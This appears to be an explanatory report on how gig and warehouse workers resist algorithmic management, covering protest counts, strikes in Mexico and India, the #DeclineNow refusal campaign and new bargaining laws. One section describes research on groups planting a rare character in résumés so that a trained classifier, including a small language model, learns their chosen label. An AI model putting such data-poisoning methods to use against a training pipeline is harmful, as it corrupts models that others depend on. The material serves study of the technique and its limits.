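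Lei's finding that app couriers protest more often is shaky, and may only hold for protests that outsiders can see. The explanation is stronger because it fits both sets of evidence. A station courier's dispute has a nearby target, the agency or its supervisor, and a dozen people can settle it there within hours. An app courier can only confront the platform, which takes more people and a more visible protest. In *Dynamics of Platform Architecture and Labor Unrest*, Chan (2025) applied Lei's framework to the 2021–2022 strikes by Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong. Drawing on 30 interviews, Chan found that the riders' solidarity was in dispute while they were trying to build it.

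### Counting the protests

The largest count of these protests is the Leeds Index, which a team at the University of Leeds compiles from news reports. It counts any incident in which workers protest over their terms of work, including strikes, log-offs and demonstrations, as well as court cases and the founding of unions or works councils. It covers ride-hailing, courier work, and meal and grocery delivery, but leaves out online work, where protests seldom reach the news.

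For their 2024 paper, Umney and colleagues collected 385,364 articles from a database that monitors news in more than 100 languages. Software removed duplicates and irrelevant stories, and people read and coded the remaining 2,023, which described 1,271 separate protests between January 2017 and August 2020. The team took 160 events from the strike map of China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, because the Chinese press under-reports strikes. Williams and Rani give a later total of 1,938 protests in 57 countries up to December 2022, and Trappmann told Arets that the index had passed 2,000 protests.

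The detailed breakdown is available only for the first 1,271 protests. The table gives the percentage of protests in each region that involved each cause or tactic. A protest could have several causes.

| | All regions | Europe | Asia | North America | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | | | | | |
| Pay | 63.4 | 62.1 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 50.4 |
| Employment status | 20.2 | 30.1 | 5.7 | 37.1 | 13.3 |
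| Health and safety | 19.1 | 7.2 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 46.7 |
| Deactivation | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| **Tactic** | | | | | |
| Strike or log-off | 38.1 | 33.9 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 30.4 |
| Demonstration | 36.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 23.4 | 52.5 |
| Legal action | 15.8 | 21.3 | 2.3 | 38.3 | 8.8 |

Pay is the leading cause in every region, although academic writing on platforms focuses more on employment status and algorithmic control. The low figure for deactivation is more surprising, given how much workers fear it. One likely reason is that a cut in pay rates affects everyone who is still working, while deactivation happens to one person at a time, who can then no longer join a log-off.

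Umney and colleagues also found that protests over pay, hours and running costs more often took the form of strikes by informal groups and small grassroots unions. Established unions were more often involved in disputes over employment status, safety, deactivation and union representation, which more often went to court. The analysis can't show whether unions lead workers to go to court or join disputes that would have gone there anyway.

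The typical protest lasted a day and involved between 11 and 99 workers, and only 40 strikes or log-offs had more than 1,000. Informal groups took part in 79.7% of the events and unions in about a third. Only 4.6% of events were of a kind that creates something permanent, such as a new union, a works council or a collective agreement. The index relies on news coverage, so it misses the quiet strikes that Zhao and Luo found in China, which may well happen elsewhere too.

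### Stoppages in Mexico and India

On 15 May 2026, hundreds of Mexican app workers stopped work for two hours, chanting "We are not partners, we are workers". They wanted fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with Uber, Didi and Rappi. UNTA, which called the stoppage, said people took part in five states and Mexico City, and that app workers in at least 15 countries held similar actions.

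A 2024 reform recognised Mexico's 1.2 million app workers as employees, with access to social security and profit-sharing, but only those who earn enough qualify, and Labor Notes puts their share at 10%. To qualify, a car driver must earn about 19,000 pesos a month (roughly $1,105), or twice the minimum wage, because the law excludes 48% of earnings to allow for costs such as petrol. Shaira Garduño Tovar, a motorcycle courier and union officer, needs about 14,000 pesos but makes 7,000 to 8,000. The union's general secretary, Sergio Guerrero, says the companies lobbied for the exclusion to keep their contributions down.

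By 24 June, when Labor Notes published its account, the threshold was unchanged and UNTA was still campaigning for an agreement. This is not surprising, since the stoppage involved hundreds of people out of 1.2 million, fewer than one in a thousand, and customers can tolerate a two-hour delay. The stoppage may have helped build the union more than it advanced the union's demands. Union officer Luis Fernando Mora Reyes described workers getting off their motorcycles to sit on the pavement and talk about the union, which reminded him of the strikers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in 1936–37.

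Indian delivery workers had attempted a much larger action five months earlier. The Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union and the Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers called strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025. They demanded an end to the ten-minute grocery delivery promised by apps such as Blinkit, which they said pushed riders to take risks in traffic. They also demanded better pay and protection against arbitrary deactivation. The unions claimed more than 170,000 participants for the second strike, which fell on New Year's Eve, one of the busiest nights of the year.

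Zomato, a food-delivery app with the same parent company as Blinkit, offered riders ₹120 to ₹150 an order during the evening peak, which it described as its usual practice for the season. The parent company's founder, Deepinder Goyal, then announced that the two apps had delivered a record 7.5 million orders that day, using more than 450,000 riders, and that the strike had not affected them. The unions and Goyal both had reasons to exaggerate, but their figures are compatible. Even if 170,000 riders went on strike across several companies, enough could have remained to deliver the orders, especially at higher pay. Riders who kept working may have gained the most from the strike that night.

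Goyal also argued that deliveries were quick because the warehouses were close to customers, and that riders did not have to hurry. But in January 2026 the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, pressed the companies to drop the promise of 10-minute delivery, and Blinkit removed "10 minutes" from its branding. The strikes had made the issue public, and the minister then won a concession that lost orders had not. However, the change in advertising does not by itself give riders more time to make deliveries.

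### Why the warehouse workers acted alone

Cheon and Erickson found "little evidence of collective action" among Amazon's warehouse workers, even though organising should in principle be easier for them than for couriers. The warehouse workers are employees with a legal right to organise, and they work in the same building. Cheon spent two years following three online communities run by these workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and interviewed 16 members. She also read union newsletters and attended a union event.

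Amazon workers resisted the tracking system mostly by tricking it. Amazon calculates each person's rate from the time between barcode scans and may discipline or dismiss anyone whose rate is too low. One worker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one place instead of walking between the shelves. Others logged out of their scanners when the system gave them a slow route, waited five minutes for it to pass the route to somebody else, and logged back in to get a better one.

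Cheon and Erickson offer two explanations for the lack of collective action. The first is that intensive measurement of each individual encourages individual responses. The slow-route trick fits this explanation well, because it improves one worker's numbers by giving a colleague the bad route. Such tricks also help to keep the system as it is. A worker who reaches the target with printed barcodes produces a record showing that the target is achievable, so managers have no reason to lower it.

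But measurement alone can't be enough to prevent collective action, because platforms also track and rate every courier individually, and couriers still strike. Cheon and Erickson cite research by Craig Gent in which a small group of warehouse workers coordinated slow-downs. One of their own interviewees had an arrangement with the person at the next station to get around the tracking. When one was away, the other scanned an item so that the system would not record the absent worker as idle.

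Amazon's managers may hinder organising more than its measurements do, and Lei's study suggests why. When the system wrongly records a worker as idle, a manager can correct the entry, so several interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with managers. Like the supervisor at a Chinese delivery station, the manager deals with complaints one by one. Workers who depend on a manager's goodwill to correct their records also risk losing it if they organise.

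The second explanation is that Amazon watches for attempts to organise and defeats them. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) examines how algorithmic management shaped the company's campaign against the union in Bessemer. Boguslaw (2025), reporting on the research for The American Prospect, describes Amazon sending anti-union messages through the devices that direct people's work. Managers scanned workers during compulsory meetings to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. Amazon also made working conditions temporarily more humane, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". Because its software sets the pace of work, Amazon can relax that pace during a campaign and tighten it afterwards.

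EPIC, an American privacy group, uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" in *Who's Got the Power?* (2026) for technology that helps employers identify, coerce or remove organisers, but acknowledges that the practice is hard to pin down. Anti-union spending is easier to trace. SAPIENS's *Inside Amazon's Union-Busting Tactics* reports that Amazon spent more than $17 million on outside consultants in two years. CAUSE, a union started by Amazon workers in North Carolina, raised funds through an online appeal and T-shirt sales, and lost its vote in February 2025 by 2,447 to 829.

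Suppression makes organising harder but does not always prevent it. In April 2022, while Cheon was still doing her research, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union by 2,654 to 2,131, despite having the same employer and the same kind of tracking as her participants. Her study could easily have missed a campaign like that, because its 16 participants came from 16 different warehouses and no two could have taken part in the same one. Many of the people she approached refused to talk, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon, and people with a campaign to hide had the most reason to refuse. Cheon's finding is therefore better evidence that warehouse workers usually cope alone than that they cannot act together.

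The online communities may be part of the reason. Cheon and Erickson found that workers rarely swapped tips in person, because of the pace of the work and the layout of the stations, and relied on the forums to learn how the system worked. A forum with members all over the country is good for that, but workers can't use it to find out who on tonight's shift would be willing to stop work. Couriers can find this out in their WhatsApp groups, which usually cover one city. The Staten Island organisers solved the problem much as UNTA does in Mexico. They spent months at the bus stop outside the warehouse, offering food to workers on their way home.

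## Can workers change an algorithm's decisions by acting together?

Some workers have tried to raise their pay without stopping work, by changing the information that the software acts on. An app's offers depend partly on what drivers do, such as which jobs they accept and when they are online. If enough drivers change their behavior together, the offers may change too. Researchers use the term algorithmic collective action for coordinated changes to an algorithm's inputs that are meant to change its decisions. Drivers for the American food-delivery app DoorDash found a method that left the next driver better off, unlike the Amazon workers' slow-route trick, which left a colleague worse off.

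### Refusing cheap orders at DoorDash

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one driver turned down an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. They reasoned that drivers who refused together could set their own minimum pay. According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow in October 2019 and urged members to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. By April 2021 the group had about 40,000 members.

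Drivers usually say that each refusal raises an order's pay by 25 cents. At that rate, an order that starts at $3 reaches $7 after 16 refusals. The increase goes to whoever eventually accepts the order, so members gain mostly from refusals by other people, as do drivers who accept everything. To fight this free riding, the group's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and called a suspension "a trip to the dungeon". One moderator, Josie Lindström, said she had suspended hundreds of people before she quit over the toxic atmosphere. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might have contributed to whatever success the group had.

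Nobody has reliably measured #DeclineNow's success. Members told Bloomberg News that they had raised pay across the country. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports the most specific figures, which come from an experiment that a group of drivers ran on themselves. Drivers who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour and 68 cents a mile, while drivers who refused low-paying ones grossed $21.15 an hour and $1.26 a mile. After deducting 57.5 cents a mile for the car, the allowance #DeclineNow used, the hourly figures are roughly $1.90 and $11.50.

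The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that collective action works. Each side drove for only about nine hours, and a driver who refuses low-paying orders can earn more by keeping time free for orders with good tips, even if nobody else refuses anything. Testing the campaign itself would require comparing the offers in towns where many drivers refuse such orders with those in towns where few do.

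Amy Lee, a driver who runs a website about gig work, thinks selective refusal works but objected that a single $7 minimum makes little sense across places with different living costs and numbers of orders.

A worker can occasionally earn more by refusing a job. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) quotes James Farrar, a British campaigner for gig workers, who turned down one Deliveroo job for 90 minutes while the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20. He could do that only because no other courier took the job first.

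### Logging off to raise fares

Uber raises its prices where drivers are scarce, which it calls surge pricing. Drivers waiting in the same place can create a shortage by logging off together, then log back on when the price has risen. This tactic is one of 30 cases of algorithmic collective action that Sigg and colleagues gathered from forums, news reports and research.

Unlike a strike, a log-off of this kind lasts minutes and makes no demands of the company. Passengers pay for the drivers' gain through higher fares. The tactic also has a free-riding problem, because a driver who stays online gets the first passengers at the higher price, and the shortage ends as drivers log back on. It suits an airport car park better than a whole city, since drivers there can see who has cheated.

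Other groups in the collection gave the software false information. Some drivers in China worked with restaurants that placed fake orders so the drivers could reach their bonus targets. Workers for the American grocery app Instacart asked customers to tip 22 cents in the app to signal that they would tip in cash at the door.

### When does refusing pay?

Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of #DeclineNow to find out when drivers would have a reason to join. The model has a fixed number of drivers, $N$, and one order arrives at each time step. The software offers it to a randomly chosen idle driver at a base pay $r$. If that driver refuses, the pay rises by $\delta$ and the software again picks an idle driver at random, possibly the same one. Members of the campaign refuse any offer below a threshold $\tau$, and all other drivers accept every offer. A driver who accepts is busy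 for $b$ steps.

It takes $b$ drivers to deliver all the orders, so there is labour oversupply when $N$ is greater than $b$, and $N/b$ measures how much. Income means hourly pay minus the cost of driving. The model then compares incomes in three ways:

- The average gain is the average income of all drivers during the campaign, minus what they would earn if nobody refused anything.
- The benefit of taking part is a member's income minus a non-member's, while the campaign is running.
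- The benefit of free riding is a non-member's income during the campaign, minus what that driver would earn without it.

The average gain is positive however small the group, because refusals can raise the price of an order but never lower it. Whether members share in that gain depends on oversupply. When there are no spare drivers, at most one is free when an order arrives. If that driver refuses, the software can only offer them the same order again for more. Members can therefore keep refusing until the offer reaches $7 without losing the job, much as Farrar did. Non-members get the base pay, so they gain nothing from free riding.

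When there are more drivers than orders, a driver outside the group may take an order after a few refusals by members have raised its price. Drivers then benefit from taking part only if the oversupply is small and the group is large.

A district with 600 orders an hour needs 300 drivers if each order keeps a driver busy for half an hour. The table assumes that half the drivers join and uses the values that Sigg and colleagues chose for DoorDash: base pay of $4, an increment of 25 cents, a threshold of $7 and driving costs of $3.60 an order. An order then needs 12 refusals to reach $7. The table gives approximate long-run averages under those rules with 10% more drivers than the district needs and with three times as many as it needs.

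| | 330 drivers | 900 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers waiting at any moment | 30 | 600 |
| Members among those waiting | 28 | 444 |
| Share of orders that members deliver | 46% | 2% |
| Hourly income if nobody refuses | $0.73 | $0.27 |
| Hourly income of a member | $5.65 | $0.09 |
| Hourly income of a non-member | $3.18 | $1.37 |
| Average hourly income during the campaign | $4.41 | $0.73 |

The incomes are tiny because a $4 order leaves 40 cents after costs. In the smaller workforce, non-members are nearly always out on a delivery, so almost everyone waiting is a member and offers often rise all the way to $7. Members earn about $2.50 an hour more than non-members, which gives them a good reason to stay in the group.

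In the larger workforce, about a quarter of the waiting drivers will accept any order. A typical order is refused two or three times before one of these drivers takes it, at around $4.65. The average driver gains 46 cents an hour, as the theory requires, but non-members get the whole gain, and members earn less than they would have without the campaign. With half the drivers taking part, joining stops raising a driver's earnings once the workforce reaches about 430, or 1.4 times the number needed.

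Real oversupply is often far higher than that. Sigg and colleagues cite a count of 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. But they find that smaller groups can succeed if the software considers only the nearest few drivers for each order, as it probably does.

They propose that members work in shifts, which reduces the number of drivers competing at any one time. Suppose that 720 of the 900 drivers join and split into four shifts of six hours. At any moment 180 members and the 180 non-members are working, so the district has 360 drivers, 1.2 times as many as it needs. Taking part would pay again. The drawback is that fewer members are online to refuse each order, so the method suits large groups. It also requires far more coordination than refusing, which each driver can do alone. The model has a constant flow of orders, so every shift is worth the same.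 In a real city demand is higher at dinner time, and members on the night shift would need some other reward.

### Planting a signal in the data

#DeclineNow exploited what drivers took to be a fixed rule, and each refusal affected only one order. Platforms also rank and sort people with models that learn from data, and a group that changes the data may change how the model treats everyone. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be.

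In their setting, a firm trains a classifier, which is a model that assigns labels to people or things. A freelance site might use one to label a résumé "database administrator". A share of the people in the data agree to do two things. They add a signal to their résumés, such as an unusual dash, and they attach the label they want to those résumés. The group succeeds if, after training, the classifier gives that label to a résumé with the dash in it, whoever wrote it. In the version that Hardt and colleagues corrected in 2024, the guarantee is:

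$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta + \epsilon}{1-2\epsilon} \cdot \xi$$

- $S(\alpha)$ is the probability of success, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn résumé gets the target label once somebody adds the signal to it.
- $\alpha$ is the share of people in the data who take part.
- $\xi$ limits how common the signal is otherwise. At most this share of the unaltered data already contains it.
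- $\Delta$ measures how badly the target label fits. Among unaltered data with the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the target label. It is 0 if the target is already the likeliest label, and never more than 1.
- $\epsilon$ measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect classifier, and the formula needs it to be below 0.5.

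Suppose a site has 100,000 résumés and 1,000 of the freelancers take part, so $\alpha$ is 0.01. One in 1,000 of the other résumés happens to contain the same dash, so $\xi$ is 0.001. Assume the worst fit ($\Delta = 1$) and a perfect classifier ($\epsilon = 0$). The formula gives a success rate of at least $1 - 99 \times 0.001$, or about 90%. With 500 members the guaranteed rate falls to about 80%, and with 100 members it is close to zero.

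A group of 1% can do this because it competes only with other résumés that contain the dash. Members outnumber those roughly 99 résumés ten to one, so a classifier learns what the dash means mostly from the group. If the signal were a word that already appears in a tenth of all résumés, the same 1,000 people would be a small minority of its users and the formula would guarantee nothing.

The effect is strongest when the firm trains its model well. A better classifier has a smaller $\epsilon$ and picks up the pattern more accurately, which raises the guarantee.

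People often cannot choose their own labels, so Hardt and colleagues also studied a group that changes only its text. Members who already have the target label add the signal, and the rest do nothing. This needs more people, especially where the label is rare among similar résumés. A group can also try to make a classifier ignore something, such as a demographic detail, by labelling its own data as if that detail were missing. Members need to know roughly how the platform labels people in general, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

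Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a gig platform. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes altering their résumés. Each group inserted a rarely used dash after every 20th word. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the result with less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that had the target skill, which was 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the skill in its predictions but didn't consistently rank it first. The position of the dash made little difference.

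The experiment uses real résumés, but the researchers played both the group and the firm, and no freelancer tried to win work this way. A label also does not guarantee income. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, points out that the theorem does not cover money. If a thousand freelancers persuade a site to label them database administrators, clients will still need the same amount of database work.

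Couriers control whether they accept an offer. If a platform trains its pay model on accepted and refused offers, a group that refuses low-paying offers also changes the training data, so its refusals could affect more than a single order. Members of #DeclineNow had no way of knowing whether DoorDash did this.

The theory also accounts for free riding. Let $c$ be the cost of joining and $\gamma$ the share of the group's success that outsiders enjoy anyway. A self-interested person joins if $S(\alpha) - c$ exceeds $\gamma S(\alpha)$, so $S(\alpha)$ must be greater than $c/(1-\gamma)$. If joining costs 0.2 on the same scale as success, and outsiders get half the benefit, people join once success passes 0.4. Above that point the group sustains itself, but somebody has to bear the cost of reaching it. A dash is easy to copy, so $\gamma$ is close to 1 for anyone who hears of it, and then no success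 rate is high enough to make joining worthwhile. Keeping the signal secret would solve this, but that is hard for a group that wants thousands of members.

### Rival groups and careless members

The original theory assumes a single group whose members all follow the instructions exactly. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each of which planted a signal and aimed at its own target. In some cases, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when the other group acted too. This can happen even if the groups are not opposed and don't know about each other, because both are altering the same model and one group's data can disturb what the model learned from the other's.

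In a second experiment, on film recommendations, two groups tried to push certain films up or down the rankings by giving them the highest or lowest possible rating. Group size mattered more than how similar the members' tastes were. A drivers' union might do better to recruit widely than to look for like-minded members, although findings from film ratings may not apply to delivery pay. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides a theory for several groups, in which the outcome depends on their size and how closely their aims match.

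Mistakes inside a group can be as damaging as a rival. In Karan, Vincent and colleagues' *Sync or Sink* (2025), the task was again to plant a character after every 20th word of a résumé, but some members used a different character or put the right one in the wrong places, as real people might. With enough errors, success fell from 100% to just under 60%.

A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than a group twice the size with a 40% error rate, even though the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.30% of the data against 0.225%). The mistakes apparently blurred the pattern that the others were trying to teach. Members of a group chat with thousands of people, many of them new, are likely to make many mistakes, so organisers would do well to choose a signal that is hard to get wrong, such as "decline anything under $7".

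### How platforms respond

These results all assume that the platform does not react. In the model of #DeclineNow, the software keeps offering orders at random and raising the price, and in the theory of planted signals, the firm trains on whatever data it receives. But DoorDash reacted to drivers who refuse orders by rewarding those who accept.

Drivers who accept at least 70% of offers and meet other targets can become "Top Dashers". According to Vice, they get priority for new orders and can work even when the app limits the number of drivers. This breaks the model's assumption that every idle driver has the same chance of an offer. Suppose the software in the earlier example always tried non-members first. In the 900-driver district, the 450 non-members could deliver everything at $4, and members would get no work. In the 330-driver district, non-members could deliver only 330 of the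 600 orders. Members would get the rest at $7 and earn about $5.50 an hour, nearly as much as before, while non-members' earnings would drop to 80 cents an hour. A platform can therefore bypass a group of refusers only if the drivers who accept everything can deliver all the orders.

Not knowing whether an app penalizes refusals may deter an individual driver as much as a penalty would. Mission Local (2022) followed Rondu Gantt, a San Francisco driver who turned down poor offers on principle, for a day in July 2022. He made $42.13 in four hours over lunch, with long waits between offers, and the app then logged him off because of its cap on active drivers. He came to suspect that his acceptance rate was costing him work. He could not test this, but in the evening he began to take every order, and he made $87.50 in about four hours. Dinner may have been busier than lunch, so a single day cannot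 show whether he was right.

In late 2019, DoorDash also changed its offer screen to show only a guaranteed minimum, so drivers learned the full amount, including any larger tip, after the delivery. The change came a month after #DeclineNow began, probably too soon to have been a response. But DoorDash later told NPR, as reported in WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike*, that it made the change because many drivers would repeatedly decline orders without high tips. Some drivers got around the change by using a second phone to run an old version of the app that still displayed the total.

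DoorDash can also weaken the tactic by lowering base pay. KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* quoted drivers who said that offers which used to start at $3 now started at $2. If each refusal adds 25 cents, an offer starting at $2 takes 20 refusals to reach $7, instead of 16. If four in five waiting drivers refuse, the chance that an order gets that far falls from 2.8% to 1.2%. Lowering the starting offer by a dollar would more than halve the number of orders that reach the drivers' minimum, without changing the rule that drivers were exploiting.

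The company can add drivers too. Dubal told Bloomberg News that DoorDash gives bonuses to new drivers, who do not know about the campaign and unintentionally act as strike-breakers. This increases oversupply, the condition under which the model predicts that members lose money.

A firm could counter planted signals by deleting odd characters before training, or by training in a way that incidentally weakens the group's influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. This can also limit what a small group achieves, so a firm may weaken a campaign while protecting its users' privacy.

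Members also risk losing their accounts, and the risk depends on the tactic. DoorDash has said that drivers are always free to reject orders, and the founders of #DeclineNow said they were not breaking the company's terms. A false label or an artificial order is harder to defend, and a platform can easily close an account over it. For this reason, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) argue in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that a group should estimate its likely effect before it changes any data. They developed ways to do this using data that members can observe, and tested them on product evaluations.

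Dubal said in 2021 that drivers who try to shift an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end". Drivers have kept declining orders, though. Asbury Park Press' *What do DoorDash drivers get paid* (2024) describes a new driver in New Jersey who posted a week's earnings on Reddit. Another driver advised them not to be afraid of declining orders that paid too little. That driver's reason was that waiting a few minutes for a better order is a good use of a driver's own time, which would be true even if no other driver did the same.

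## Can workers bargain over the algorithm that manages them?

#DeclineNow took a legal risk as well as a practical one when it told drivers to hold out for $7. DoorDash classes its drivers as self-employed, so their agreement on a minimum price could count as price-fixing. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, so the drivers could not have defended the agreement by showing that $7 was reasonable. Anyone who lost money because of it could have sued for three times the loss.

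A union contract on pay is also an agreement on price, which can be a legal problem for self-employed workers. Platform workers have taken two routes around it. In Canada and Spain, some became employees and then bargained as other employees do. In three American states, Uber and Lyft drivers have won the right to bargain while remaining self-employed. Only the first route had produced contracts by late November 2026.

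### How a state lifts the ban

Employees can bargain over pay because Congress exempted their unions from competition law. Courts have not settled whether the exemption also covers the self-employed. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race, even though they were independent contractors, because their dispute was about payment for their labour. A driver also supplies a car, so another court might rule differently in a case about drivers.

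A state can offer firmer protection. The Supreme Court has held since 1943 that federal competition law does not stop a state from replacing competition with its own regulation. The state must adopt that policy clearly, and its officials must actively supervise the private parties who carry it out. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2015 to give drivers bargaining rights, but a federal appeals court found in 2018 that the ordinance met neither condition. The state legislature had never authorised drivers and companies to agree on fees, and the city, rather than the state, provided the supervision.

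Massachusetts, California and Illinois have since passed laws that follow those conditions closely. The Massachusetts and Illinois laws declare a policy "to displace competition with regulation" of drivers' working terms. In all three states, the union and the companies only recommend terms, and a state body decides whether to make them binding. The companies need this approval as much as the drivers do, because an industry-wide pay deal is also an agreement between Uber and Lyft on what they pay, which would normally be illegal as well.

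### Becoming employees first

British Columbia changed its law in 2023 to treat online platform workers as employees. Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, credits that change with making it possible for Uber drivers in Victoria to unionise. They joined Local 1518 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) in July 2025. According to the law firm Aird & Berlis, more than 500 of the roughly 700 drivers who regularly worked in the city signed union cards. That was over 70%, well above the 55% at which the province certifies a union without a vote.

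Uber drivers in Victoria ratified a four-year contract on 28 April 2026. Phan Nay (2026), in *Victoria Uber Drivers Get Wage Bonuses, Wellness Fund*, reports that it covers about 1,000 people and gives them bonuses, a right to appeal customer ratings and a $500 fund for sick pay or extended benefits. The Martlet, a local student newspaper, adds that fees for cancelled and out-of-region rides will rise every year and that disputes now follow a formal process. The contract also provides for face-to-face representation, according to HRD's *Uber drivers ratify first union contract in Canada*.

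Of the reported terms, the right to appeal a rating comes closest to regulating the algorithm. It lets a driver correct bad information before Uber's software acts on it, but Uber still decides how much ratings matter. The drivers had wanted more. Daily Hive's *'National precedent': Uber ride-hailing drivers in Victoria granted union status* lists transparency in the rating system and fair deactivation procedures among the campaign's aims. The reported pay gains are bonuses and two special fees, on top of whatever the app offers for an ordinary trip. None of the reported terms covers how the software prices trips or chooses drivers for them.

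Couriers for Just Eat in Spain, whom the company employs, went further. In December 2021, Just Eat signed an agreement with the country's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT. Just Eat pays the couriers by the hour, at about €8.50 when the agreement began, so its software doesn't set a price for each order. The hourly wage may be the most effective clause on algorithms in any of these contracts, even though it doesn't mention algorithms, because couriers don't need to know how an app would price a delivery.

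The agreement also covers the software. Just Eat must tell worker representatives about the parameters and rules behind systems that affect working conditions, though Spanish law already required some of this disclosure. The systems may not use data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex or nationality, and the company must keep a human supervising them. The unions can raise questions through a joint "algorithm committee", but if they object to how the software hands out orders, Just Eat can still leave it unchanged.

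### Bargaining as self-employed drivers

An American state could not simply copy British Columbia, because federal law governs collective bargaining by private-sector employees. States can set up their own systems only for workers federal law doesn't cover, such as independent contractors. All three state laws exclude any driver who counts as an employee under federal labour law. If a court decided that Uber drivers were employees under that law, they would leave the state system and have to start again under the federal one.

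Massachusetts voters approved their law in November 2024 as a ballot measure called Question 3. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* first defines which drivers count as "active". The state takes everyone who gave at least five rides in the past six months and counts those above the group's median number of rides. Without this step, a union would have to find thousands of people who drove only briefly.

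A union that signs up 5% of active drivers receives contact details for all of them, and the companies must tell drivers about the campaign. In most of the disputes described earlier, organisers had to find colleagues at restaurants, petrol stations and bus stops. A union that signs up 25% becomes the representative of every driver in the industry, unless a rival union or a group of opponents gathers support from 25% within a week and forces an election.

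The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations counted 31,882 active drivers, so the App Drivers Union needed just under 8,000 signatures. The union claims to represent about 70,000 people, so support from one driver in nine was enough. In Victoria, seven in ten regular drivers had signed. A low threshold makes it much easier to form a union in an industry with high turnover, but a union that barely reached it can't count on most drivers to log off when it asks them to.

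The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations certified a rideshare drivers' union on 22 May 2026. According to the department's *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, the union represents drivers for Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies, but not food couriers. A driver who also delivers meals for Uber Eats is therefore represented only when driving passengers.

Contract talks between Massachusetts rideshare drivers and Uber and Lyft began in August. Solis (2026), in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, reported on 17 November that the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration, disagreed about the steps that should come before a deactivation, and had not yet discussed pay. Drivers rallied in Boston that day. CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, while a photo caption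 in Adame (2026), in *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*, refers to hundreds. Union leaders complained that the companies lacked urgency. Two days later, Marinelli (2026), in *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract*, still described the contract as something drivers hoped to win.

From 18 November either side could ask the state for a mediator. If 30 days of mediation fail, either side can ask for an arbitrator to decide the terms, but first the state must hold a vote in which drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter choose between arbitration and removing the union. A company that expects the union to lose the vote has a reason to let the talks fail. So does a union that expects to win easily, because an arbitrator might give it more than the companies would. The vote would be the first measure of how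 many drivers support the union beyond those who signed for it.

California and Illinois are further behind. The California Legislature's *AB-1340 Transportation network company drivers* (2025) became law in October 2025, and unions have been able to submit signatures since May 2026. Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, found drivers organising in June over low pay, petrol prices and the secrecy of pay calculations. In August, CHRO Association's *Platform Worker Unionization Gains Ground in the States* (2026) described them as still forming a union. The governor of Illinois signed its law on 7 August, according to Hancock, Moore and Nowicki (2026), in *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*,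 signatures collected before the law took effect do not count, and companies had 90 days from the effective date to supply the first list of drivers, so contract talks there are some way off.

The table compares the three laws. The numbers of drivers come from the union campaigns, so they are probably generous.

| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers covered | 70,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
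| Active drivers who must sign before the union gets the contact list | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Active drivers who must sign before the union can bargain | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Main subjects | Pay, benefits, grounds for deactivation, appeals | Pay, benefits, deactivation | Pay, benefits, deactivation, earnings data |
| Law reserves the algorithm to the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrator can set pay | Yes | No, only recommend it | Yes |
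| Who approves the result | Drivers' vote, then the state's Secretary of Labor | Union's own ratification, then the state labour relations board | Drivers' vote, then the state Department of Labor |
| Latest stage | Talks under way (November 2026) | Drivers forming a union (August 2026) | Law signed (August 2026) |

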